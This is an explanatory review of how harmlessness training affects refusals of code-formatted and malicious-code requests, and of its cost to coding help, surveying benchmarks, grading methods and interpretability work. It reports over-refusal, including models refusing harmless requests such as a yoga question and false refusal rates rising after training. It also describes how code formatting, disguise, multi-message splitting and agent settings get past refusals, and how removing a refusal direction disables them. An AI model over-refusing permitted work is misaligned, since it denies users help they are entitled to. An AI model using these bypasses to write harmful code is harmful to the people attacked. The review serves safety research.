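# Harmlessness training for code-formatted requests and its cost to coding help

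## How models learn to refuse, and what is different about code

Harmlessness training teaches a language model to decline requests likely to cause harm. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and program code. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so developers use examples and rewards to teach it to refuse. Most of the examples are in ordinary language, but programmers often give a model code and want code back. Developers therefore need to know whether refusals learned from English sentences hold when a harmful request arrives as code or asks for a program. They also need to know how much legitimate programming help is lost when they train the model to refuse those requests too.

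### Training by example, then by reward

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a request and a desired answer, and adjust the model until the desired answers become more probable. For a harmful request the desired answer is a refusal. Ordinary requests with helpful answers go into the same mix, since a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

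$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ a refusal, while $x_b$ is a benign request and $y_a$ a helpful answer. In the supervised case, $\ell$ is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the desired answer, summed over its tokens (words or fragments of words). The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to everything else.

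No term in this formula represents harm. Training makes a sentence like "I can't assist with that" more likely after some requests and less likely after others, and the model has to learn from the examples what the harmful requests have in common. Xue and colleagues point out that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, such as "can you help me", which can come to trigger refusals by itself. The model can also fail to refuse a harmful request that doesn't resemble the examples.

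The data used to teach refusal is often simple and limited. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two benign requests for each harmful one and drew every refusal at random from 20 stock sentences, so that the model would not fix on a single phrase. Refusals can make up a much smaller share of the data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals were about 5% of the data and the model then gave safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The share may be smaller still for large models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open NVIDIA model whose fine-tuning set held about 4,000 safety examples and 4.2 million competitive programming examples, or roughly one to a thousand. Raw counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because developers can train on a small dataset many times, as NVIDIA did for the model in *Nemotron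 3 Nano* (2025).

The second step works on answers that the model itself produces. In preference training, people or a grading model compare two answers to the same request, and the update makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each answer a number and the update favours high scores. Everything then depends on what the grader rewards. Older practice rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which two graders score the answer, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

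$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so earns a reward of 0. A blunt refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.2 earns 0.2, and a general explanation that leaves out the operational detail might earn 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to say something useful whenever it can do so safely, and to keep the answer general when the details could do damage.

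A modern model can do more than fully comply or flatly refuse. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to choose between a direct answer, restricted high-level guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. NVIDIA's response modes for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) include a short refusal with an explanation, a pointer to resources such as a helpline, and an answer to the benign part of a request that ignores the malicious part. This range of responses is probably better for users, but it makes refusals harder to count.

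### Why the examples are mostly in ordinary language

Judging by published recipes, one reason may be that developers reuse the same few datasets. NVIDIA took the unsafe requests for *Nemotron 3 Nano* from four public datasets, two aimed at content-safety risks and two at common jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), and it lists no safety dataset devoted to code. Yang and colleagues then took their 4,000 examples from that model's data. Content-safety categories such as self-harm developed around chat, where both requests and refusals are written in sentences.

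Existing examples that teach a model which coding requests to refuse and which to fulfil are scarcer. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) found 744 malicious-code requests in one widely used safety dataset. New examples presumably also take more work to write, since someone has to tell an attack tool from the nearly identical tool that a security tester uses. And a developer whose model refuses reliably in plain-language tests may see no need to add code examples.

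### Two different things called "code"

A code-formatted request is written as code, such as an unfinished function, regardless of what it asks for. A malicious-code request, usually written in ordinary language, asks for a working program that would do harm.

A harmless task shows the difference in form. Someone who wants a function that adds one to every number in a list could type: "Please write a Python function that adds one to each number in a list." Or they could type this, adapted from a problem by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

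```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
```

The second version is the opening line of a function plus a docstring (a short description that programmers put inside the code), and the model's job is to fill in the rest. It calls for the same program as the first version but isn't phrased as a request.

A harmful request can be formatted as code, ask for harmful software, or both. For example, a code-formatted request might ask for harmful text that isn't a program. A model might handle one kind of request well and the other badly, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

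Published tests often blur this distinction. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts and sorted them partly by whether the model receives a description in words or existing code to complete, translate or change. Descriptions in words are the most common. Only two collections include existing code, RMCBench as a distinct second mode and RedCode as a sub-case. There is therefore much less direct evidence on the effect of a request's form than on malicious-code requests in general.

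Many collections also mix requests for programs with requests for knowledge, such as how a type of malware works. A program may run as delivered, whereas a person still has to act on an explanation. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, pooled 6,675 prompts from eight collections and had five models from different companies vote on how to label each one. The majority label was "program" for 4,748 prompts and "knowledge" for 1,923. In AdvBench, an older collection that many studies have reused, only 129 of 520 prompts ask for a program, so a refusal rate on the full set mostly reflects other kinds of requests. Two models with the same "malicious-code refusal rate" may behave quite differently if they were tested on collections with different mixes of requests.

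This section also excludes "code security" tests that check whether the program a model writes for a harmless request contains exploitable bugs, because those tests don't measure refusal.

### Counting harmful answers and false refusals

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Papers call it the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is a plain question. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both, but neither means much alone, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect harmful-answer rate and one that refuses nothing gets a perfect false refusal rate.

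The easiest way to identify refusals is to search answers for stock phrases. Xue and colleagues did this on both sides, treating a harmful request as successful when the answer contained no phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". Keyword search works poorly for code because it would count a broken or irrelevant program with no apology as a harmful answer, and an apology followed by a complete working program as a refusal.

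The common alternative is to use a second model as a judge, which reads both the request and the answer. A judge can detect that a program is useless or that an answer complied despite apologizing, but it also makes errors. MalwareBench, one of the collections in Young and Moody's review, included a check against 300 expert-labelled answers, in which GPT-4o matched the experts' labels about 80% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 67%. Errors at that rate would matter less if they were spread evenly across models and kinds of request, but there is reason to doubt that they are for code, because deciding whether a program would work is harder than deciding whether a paragraph is dangerous. None of the thirteen collections reports a standard measure of agreement between independent raters on its refusal labels.

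Judges can also refuse to vote on a prompt. One of Young and Moody's five judges returned content-policy refusals on 123 of the 6,675 prompts.

A subtler problem arises when the same model grades both training and the final test, because the trained model may simply have learned what that grader scores highly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, but uses two other models to evaluate safety after reinforcement training. It also reports safety, refusal rate and a coding score in separate columns, so readers can see whether one got worse as another improved.

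The best-known test for false refusals is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, with killing a person. Harmless requests that look harmful are known as borderline examples, and developers use them in training as well as in tests. Röttger and colleagues read the answers themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but then helps anyway. The prompts are single English sentences, and few concern programming, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence about how a model treats an unfinished function or a security engineer's script.

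### Checking whether the code works

Coding utility, meaning how well a model does legitimate programming tasks, is easier to measure because a computer can run the answer. The standard figure is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's single answer passes all the tests. It is the simplest case of a measure that Chen and colleagues define for $k$ attempts. If the model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ passes is:

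$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. For $k=1$ this reduces to $c/n$. Many studies generate just one answer per task with the randomness switched off, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), and then each task simply counts as solved or unsolved.

Two sets of tasks recur, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. HumanEval+ has 164 short Python problems, each an unfinished function with a docstring, and checks each answer against an average of about 764 tests. MBPP+ has 378 basic Python problems described in words and adds an average of 104 tests per task to the original three, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

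The plus sign in HumanEval+ marks the tests that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added to HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They added them because the original, with fewer than ten tests per task, let wrong programs through. One ChatGPT answer was meant to return a sorted list of the elements that two lists share, but its last line scrambled the order. It still passed every original test.

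These test sets are small. One HumanEval+ task is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point, so a two-point fall after harmlessness training is about three tasks, which could easily be noise. On MBPP+ the same fall is seven or eight tasks. HumanEval+ problems are themselves legitimate code-formatted requests, so if training had taught a model to refuse all unfinished functions, its score would collapse, since a refusal passes no tests. But the tasks involve lists, strings and arithmetic, and nothing in them looks dangerous, so a steady score doesn't show whether the model now refuses to write a port scanner for a network administrator.

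### What a programmer can lose

The most visible loss is the refusal of a legitimate request, which leaves the programmer without help or makes them rephrase and explain. The false refusal rate measures this loss if the test requests resemble real programming work.

Damage to coding help is harder to spot when the model answers a request but writes worse code. The program fails, perhaps because the new training disturbed the model's existing skills. Pass@1 catches some of these failures, but *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that functional tests don't measure security, readability, maintainability or efficiency. Code could get worse in any of these ways with no change in pass@1.

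Safety training can also make answers slower or vaguer. NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Super* includes a short passage of reasoning about safety before the reply to a safety-related request. The extra tokens take time, though the delay may be too small to notice on a long programming job. Vagueness seems the more serious risk. Under the product reward of Yuan and colleagues, a safe overview can score higher than a refusal. This helps someone who would otherwise have got nothing, but not a security tester who needed a working script and would have got one from an older model. A keyword count would not detect that loss because the model didn't refuse, and HumanEval+ would not detect it because it contains no such task.

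Yuan and colleagues measure usefulness directly by having a reasoning model grade each answer from 1 to 4 against the user's stated goal. They average only the scores of answers that the grader judged safe, so the averages for two models with different safety rates cover somewhat different sets of answers.

A study that measures one of these losses gives no information about the other two. "No loss of coding ability" usually means that pass@1 held steady on a few hundred harmless exercises, and a model can achieve that while still refusing security engineers' requests or answering them only in generalities.

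## Tests that compare refusals of text requests and code requests

Researchers noticed early that refusals learned from sentences could fail on code. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote harmful requests as code and got past the refusals of every model they tested more than 80% of the time. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 series. Those models are long out of date, but *CodeMimicry* (2026) again reports that refusals don't transfer reliably to code. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that coding agents mostly kept refusing when only the form of a direct request changed, but did not always refuse when the harmful task came as part of ordinary programming work.

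These researchers were all looking for ways past refusals, and they report the ones that worked. Their success rates show that the weakness exists, but are a poor estimate of how often a model would help someone who simply pasted in a half-written harmful program. Estimating that requires a fixed set of requests that nobody has tuned against the models, plus comparable requests in plain language.

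### Harmful requests written as code

Three of the collections in Young and Moody's review include existing code: RMCBench (2024), RedCode (2024) and JAWS-Bench (2025). RMCBench looks like strong evidence for a gap in refusals between text and code requests. The eleven models tested refused 40.4% of the requests that described a malicious program in words, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code to complete or translate.

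However, the text and code requests differ in more than their format. Someone who supplies part of a malicious program and wants it translated is asking for less new harmful work than someone who wants the whole program. The purpose may also be harder to recognise from code than from a description that names it. Either difference could account for some of the 29 points.

RedCode comes closer to a matched comparison, and its result is the opposite of RMCBench's. Its main part has 4,050 test cases in which a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text) receives an instruction to do something risky. The instructions come both in words and as code snippets. Across 19 models in three agent frameworks, agents rejected the code versions more often than the versions in words. One possible reason is that a snippet specifies the dangerous operation, which a sentence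 can leave vague. RedCode shows that code doesn't always weaken refusals, but it doesn't refute RMCBench, because running a risky command is a different task from writing malware.

JAWS-Bench also tests coding agents, and its results fall between those of the earlier tests. Seven models accepted 61% of harmful requests made in words. When the agents were given a partly written malicious program to finish, attacks succeeded on average about 71% of the time for single files and 75% for projects with several files. As in RMCBench, the rate was higher for code, but the difference is much smaller, and the text and code conditions again used different requests.

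The amount of code around a request may affect refusals as much as the presence of code does. *Willing but Unable* (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters the same instructions alongside code from two collections. The model refused about 73% of the prompts built on longer applications and 5% of those built on short snippets. A smaller model from the same family refused 0% of the prompts with longer applications and 6.7% of those with snippets, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

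### Sorting requests by what they ask for

Most of the remaining evidence concerns ordinary-language requests for malicious code. The most careful work on classifying them is a pair of prompt banks by Young and Moody. The smaller bank, presented in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), draws on 3,133 prompts from four collections. The larger, *Code as a Weapon*, adds four more collections, for a total of 6,675 prompts.

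Both use the same sorting procedure. Each of the five judge models reads a prompt along with definitions of the two labels and eight worked examples, then returns a single word. A prompt is a request for a program if a full answer would be software that someone could run, and a request for knowledge if it would be an explanation, a plan or step-by-step instructions. The verb doesn't determine the label, so a request to "develop" a scheme counts as a request for knowledge if the answer would be a written plan.

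Each prompt gets the label that at least three judges choose. For the larger bank, the judges came from NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, and only four prompts had no majority label.

Young and Moody measure the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of judge pairs that agree on a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the panel splits four to one on a prompt, for instance, six of the ten pairs agree, so the share for that prompt is 0.6. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the judges labelled at random but used each label as often as they really did.

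In the larger bank, the observed agreement $P_o$ was 0.904. The judges chose "program" in about 71% of their votes, so labels assigned randomly at those rates would agree about $0.71^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.59$ of the time. Kappa is then $(0.904 - 0.59)/(1 - 0.59)$, or about 0.77 (0.767 before rounding). This means the judges reached roughly three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is "substantial" on the usual scale. All five agreed on 77% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95%.

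Kappa can mislead when nearly every prompt has the same label. On MalwareBench, pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was slightly below zero, because judges who almost always answer "program" would agree about 99% of the time by chance. Four of the eight collections have this problem, and Young and Moody recommend looking at raw agreement for those. On CySecBench, a large set of cybersecurity prompts generated by language models, the kappa of 0.664 reflects real disagreement.

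The labels also stayed mostly the same when the panel of judges changed. An earlier panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had labelled the 3,133 prompts in the smaller bank, and the newer panel gave the same label to 94.5% of them. Both panels included Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 replaced its predecessor GLM-5, so the panels were less independent than Young and Moody suggest when they describe them as having no judge in common. The result is still reassuring, because the other three of the newer panel's five judges came from companies that weren't on the earlier panel or from a different line of models.

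A bigger limitation is that no people labelled the prompts for comparison, so the agreement shows only that language models apply a written rule consistently. People would probably agree with the models on most prompts, since the rule is simple, but perhaps not on the borderline ones. Using only two labels also increased agreement, which was lower in a pilot with extra labels for mixed and unclear prompts.

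The larger bank's 4,748 program requests are grouped by output, but they differ in other ways. ASTRA, a collection whose prompts present harmful requests as legitimate professional work, supplies 1,993 of them. Another 971 come from Scam2Prompt, whose prompts are innocent-looking developer requests that never mention a harmful aim. The danger is that the model's code may include the web address of a scam site. It would make little sense to expect a model to refuse such requests, and one that did would be useless to many ordinary developers. More than 60% of the program requests therefore disguise a harmful purpose or don't state one, so a single refusal rate for the whole set would be hard to interpret.

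### The gap across thirteen coding models

The prompt banks only classify requests, so Young and Moody ran a separate study of thirteen models specialised for coding to learn whether models treat knowledge requests and program requests differently. According to their review, the models refused nearly all of the knowledge requests but substantially fewer of the program requests. The difference between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

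If the model with the largest gap refused every knowledge request, it refused only about 28% of the program requests. The model with the smallest gap refused the two kinds of request at almost the same rate. If the figures are right, specialising a model for code does not have to produce a large gap.

Young and Moody called the study unpublished in May 2026, and it still appears to be in December. Readers therefore can't check which models it covered or how it identified refusals. They also can't tell whether most models had large gaps or a single outlier produced the 71.8.

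Even if every number is correct, the gap in refusal rates doesn't isolate the effect of code. The most obvious problem is that the program requests and knowledge requests differ in subject as well as format. A model might refuse to plan a violent attack but agree to write spyware because its developer considered violence more serious, or because its training included more refusals about violence.

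The prompts also came from different sources. According to Young and Moody, all 388 knowledge requests they prepared came from AdvBench, while the 1,554 program requests came from four collections, including 129 from AdvBench. AdvBench covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware, so the two sets differ in subject. It has also been public since July 2023, which has given developers years to train and test against it, and models with harmlessness training already refused its plain prompts almost every time in the original experiments. Near-perfect refusal of the knowledge requests may partly reflect developers' familiarity with AdvBench, in which case the gap would overstate how much worse models are at refusing program requests.

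The study also provides little evidence about code-formatted requests, since nearly all of the prompts on both sides are in ordinary English. The main exception is the part of RMCBench that supplies existing code. That part has roughly 190 prompts, or about an eighth of the program requests, judging by how RMCBench's two refusal rates combine into its average.

The same data allow a better comparison. Young and Moody kept AdvBench's 129 program requests so that researchers could compare them with the collection's 388 knowledge requests. This comparison would remove the difference in source and much of the difference in familiarity. The requests would still differ in subject, but a large gap between the two sets would be considerably more convincing than the headline range.

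*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that what a request asks for matters even when the topic stays the same. It found that models generally stopped refusing when a request for usable harmful content became a request to explain the same topic. This is probably compatible with the thirteen-model result, where the knowledge requests were the ones that models refused, because "knowledge" covers detailed plans and instructions as well as explanations. A model may treat a plan for a crime much more like a harmful program than like an encyclopedia entry.

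The thirteen-model result is therefore reasonable evidence that some coding models refuse malware requests less reliably than they refuse the standard harmful requests in chat safety tests, though it only weakly supports the claim that this happens because the malware requests ask for code.

### Why refusal rates from different collections don't compare

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of prompts released between July 2023 and October 2025. They decided against combining the published refusal rates because they thought a pooled figure would be uninterpretable. The collections range from about 100 prompts to 12,662 and were built by seven different methods, from writing every prompt by hand to having language models generate them.

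The results the review reports for five of the collections show how much the tests vary. Among the five, MOCHA includes harmful requests spread over several messages, and CIRCLE tests hosted tools that run code for the user.

| Collection | Requests | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| RMCBench | Malicious programs described in words | 11 | Refused 40.4% |
| RMCBench | Existing code to complete or translate | 11 | Refused 11.5% |
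| MalwareBench | Plain requests for malicious programs | 29 | Refused 60.9% |
| MalwareBench | Disguised versions of the same requests | 29 | Refused 39.9% |
| MOCHA | Requests in one message or across several | 20 | Average refusal from 2.5% to 54.5%, depending on the model |
| CIRCLE | Running code that uses up computing resources | 7 | o4-mini refused 7.1%, GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% |
| JAWS-Bench | Requests in words, given to coding agents | 7 | Accepted 61%; 27% ran from start to finish |

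RMCBench's descriptions and MalwareBench's plain requests look like the most similar tests in the table, but their refusal rates differ by 20 points. The newer models in MalwareBench may refuse more, its requests may be more blatant, or its grader may count more answers as refusals. The published averages don't show which of these explains the difference.

Disguising requests can change the result as much as the choice of prompt collection. Disguise lowered the average refusal rate in MalwareBench by 21 points, and spreading a harmful task over several messages lowered one model's refusal rate in MOCHA by 54 points. A collection with a high proportion of disguised prompts will therefore make the same model look much less safe.

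The tests also define failure differently. JAWS-Bench reports that agents accepted 61% of the requests in words, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. Either number could serve as a harmful-answer rate, but 27% is closer to the actual damage, while 61% better measures whether the model tried to refuse. CIRCLE differs again because the code would run on the provider's own system. A provider that limits computing time for every program may have less reason to train its model to refuse these requests.

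Comparisons are more reliable when only one thing changes. One set of requests scored by one grader can rank models, at least on the kinds of request it contains. Researchers can also test the same model on the same requests in two settings. JAWS-Bench reports that harmful requests succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model worked inside an agent as when it answered a plain prompt. That ratio is better evidence of the effect of using an agent than any comparison between JAWS-Bench and a test of chat models.

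### Ordinary coding models and coding agents

If training on code weakened refusals in general, models specialised for coding should do worse than general models on the same test. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) provide a rough check in *Code Red!*. They hand-wrote 509 harmful programming prompts, covering malware, copyright violations, and unfair or dangerous uses of software, and gave them to 70 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

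The grading was more detailed than in most of the thirteen collections. It sorted answers into refusals, harmless information, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. Three of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers independently and agreed almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on those labels to grade the rest, and it agreed with the human labels with a kappa of about 0.82.

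The three coding models in the study ranked within the range of the general models. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked all 70 models from the fewest harmful answers given without a warning to the most, DeepSeek's coding model came 20th, just behind its general chat model, which came 18th. Google's coding version of PaLM 2 came 49th, ahead of the two general chat versions at 56th and 70th. Mistral's Codestral Mamba did badly, at 62nd, but several general models did worse.

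Three models are too few to settle the question, and the study excluded the most expensive models of the time. But in the two cases where a coding model had a closely related general model, there's no sign that specialisation did much harm. The developer's other choices seem to have mattered more. Hermes models, which outside developers had fine-tuned from several base models, were among the most likely to give harmful answers. Google's Gemma 2 models rarely gave harmful answers or refused outright, and usually offered harmless information instead.

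Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers without a warning, though the correlation was modest (−0.27). Refusals and warnings were the most common responses to malware prompts, while copyright prompts mostly got harmless information. A model's overall score on this test therefore depends on the mix of subjects, as it does in the thirteen collections.

Testing is harder with agents because steps that each look routine can together produce a harmful result. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that would have harmful consequences but don't state any harmful intent. They tested nine agents in OpenHands, a framework that lets a model write and run code on a user's behalf. Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. A separate check on each step caught substantially more harmful cases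 than the agents' own refusals of the initial request, but it still missed some.

This limits what we can learn about an agent from its refusal rate. A model with excellent refusal training may reasonably begin work on a request that looks legitimate, and the important question is whether it stops once the consequences become clear. Xu and colleagues found that having the agent think through its actions and their likely results beforehand provided a meaningful part of the benefit of checking every step.

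### A comparison that would isolate the effect of code

A cleaner test would include four requests for each harmful topic. Two would ask for a program, one in ordinary words and one as unfinished code. The other two would ask for harmful text, again in both forms. Comparing refusals of the same request in its two forms would show the effect of form. Comparing refusals of program and text requests in the same form would show the effect of asking for a program rather than text.

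The test would also need harmless requests in each form, since a model might refuse anything that looks unusual. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows this problem in tests that used encoded prompts rather than code requests. Four models scored within 0.08 of each other on harmful encoded requests, but their scores on harmless ones spread over two thirds of the possible range. Testing only harmful requests would have made the four look about equally good, even though some were reacting far more to the encoding than to the content.

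None of the thirteen collections contains all four kinds of request. Only RMCBench, RedCode and JAWS-Bench include existing code. The judges labelled all 473 RMCBench prompts and 160 RedCode prompts in the larger bank as requests for a program. The code in JAWS-Bench is malicious programs for an agent to finish.

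## Why refusals learned in ordinary language may not carry over

Without a test of that kind, explanations of the gap rest on indirect evidence. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons safeguards fail as not well enough understood, which is still fair for code. One explanation, mismatched generalization, is that the refusal training examples cover too narrow a range. Another, the code-completion hypothesis, is that models learn a habit from code that works against refusing. Recent work on refusal triggers studies which features of a request cause a refusal, and may help explain both false and missed refusals.

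### Two explanations and where they disagree

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of mismatched generalization. A model's abilities extend across all the text and code in its pretraining data. Harmlessness training uses far less data, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as prone to overfitting the patterns in that data. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unfamiliar form and fulfil it, because none of its refusal examples took that form.

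The code-completion hypothesis comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that harmful answers became more common as inputs came closer to ordinary code. They suggested that training on code gives models a bias towards completing it, which can outweigh safety. This is plausible because, in the code files used for pretraining, the text after half a function is nearly always the other half, and almost never an objection to the function's purpose. The hypothesis resembles competing objectives, the other failure that Wei and colleagues describe, in which a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe.

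Both explanations predict missed refusals when someone supplies an unfinished harmful function, but their predictions differ in other cases. If the problem is a completion habit, it should mostly disappear when there is nothing to complete, and it should be worse in models with more training on code. Mismatched generalization predicts missed refusals for requests in any form that the refusal examples left out, including forms unrelated to programming. Inside the model, a completion habit could override a refusal the model was about to give, whereas under mismatched generalization the model may never begin to refuse.

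Adding refusals of harmful code to the training data wouldn't show which explanation is right. If the gap closed, the result would fit both, because the new examples would widen the range of refusal and also weaken the habit.

In the tests described in the previous section, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no clear sign that coding models did worse than general ones, which is mild evidence against a strong completion habit. That habit also can't explain much of the gap that Young and Moody reported across thirteen coding models, because nearly all the prompts they used were ordinary English with no code to finish. Mismatched generalization could explain the gap if the models' training had included few refusals of requests for programs.

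Evidence from forms other than code suggests that distance from the training examples doesn't fully explain why refusals fail to carry over. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original English and in four versions that kept the meaning but changed the wording or the language. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original and a harmful one in at least one other version. When the researchers repeated the original requests five times with two of the models, no answer changed from safe to harmful, so chance is an unlikely cause.

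But no version was consistently the most dangerous, and most of the statistically significant changes made the models safer. With the new versions, the models also refused 6% to 18% of harmless prompts they had answered before. If models just refused less as requests moved away from familiar English, more of the errors should have been answers to harmful prompts. None of the versions was program code, though, and developers may already train on several languages, so this is only weak evidence about code.

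### Refusal inside the model

As a model reads a request, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept can correspond to a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions ($H$) and 128 harmless ones ($B$), and subtracted one average from the other:

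$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ denotes the activations at one layer, just after the end of request $x$. The researchers computed $r$ at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the version with the best effect on refusal. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. Removing the direction $r$ from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

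Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found whole families of directions that can control it, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions as an open question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. The more important limitation for code is that Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from ordinary-language instructions. It shows how models refuse requests written in prose, and a harmful function might not move the activations the same way.

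Other researchers have looked for refusal in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted the resulting refusals. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activations separately. On 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying the attention weights produced 8.

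Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. Layers 8–11 did best. They also came first in all six searches for the most useful combination, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. But that block produced only 13 refusals by itself, so refusal is concentrated in those layers and also depends on others.

The same weights also transferred false refusals. The full set of MLP weights made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, but the researchers had chosen prompts likely to trigger false refusals. In a smaller test with 30 prompts of each kind, leaving out one block raised correct refusals from 19 to 24 and cut false refusals from 11 to 9. Correct and false refusals seem to share much of the same mechanism, but a developer may be able to increase correct refusals without increasing false ones. Both pairs of models were small, at 7 to 8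 billion parameters, and the test prompts were ordinary sentences.

### Comparing the signals for text and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new defence, makes the closest comparison of text and code inputs. Following earlier work, it measures two directions. The harmfulness direction, read at the last token of the request, tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. The refusal direction, read just after the request ends, tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

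In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, plain harmful requests activated both directions. Requests disguised in ordinary language activated only one. Requests disguised as code activated neither and produced activations close to those of harmless prompts.

This favours mismatched generalization, because if the models had detected the harm and completed the code anyway, the harmfulness direction should have been active. But Chua and colleagues computed both directions from prose, and a model might represent harmful code along some other, unmeasured direction. Their harmless prompts were also conversation, so the result may partly reflect a general difference between code and chat. They also analysed only code requests that had got past refusals, which may not resemble a harmful function that someone simply pastes in.

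The paper is inconsistent about what happens once the model starts to answer. In one passage, answers to the code requests show moderate activation of both directions, clearly apart from harmless answers, but later passages group them with the harmless ones. This matters because a signal during the answer could help developers train the model to stop partway through.

Recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* that code models fine-tuned on harmful examples fulfilled nearly all harmful requests, even though their activations still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

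The training results in *HARC* are more informative than the activations. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned both models on refusals of harmful requests in ordinary language, mixed with harmless chat. They also tried preference training on a different dataset. A third method, their own, trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to activate together on harmful requests. The harmful-answer rates below are for requests reworded in ordinary language and requests disguised as code.

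| Model and training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, code | False refusals, XSTest | HumanEval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, before | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama, refusal fine-tuning | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 60.4% |
| Llama, preference training | 3.5% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 59.1% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, before | 74.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 64.0% |
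| Qwen, refusal fine-tuning | 15.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, preference training | 34.5% | 39.7% | 16.5% | 64.0% |
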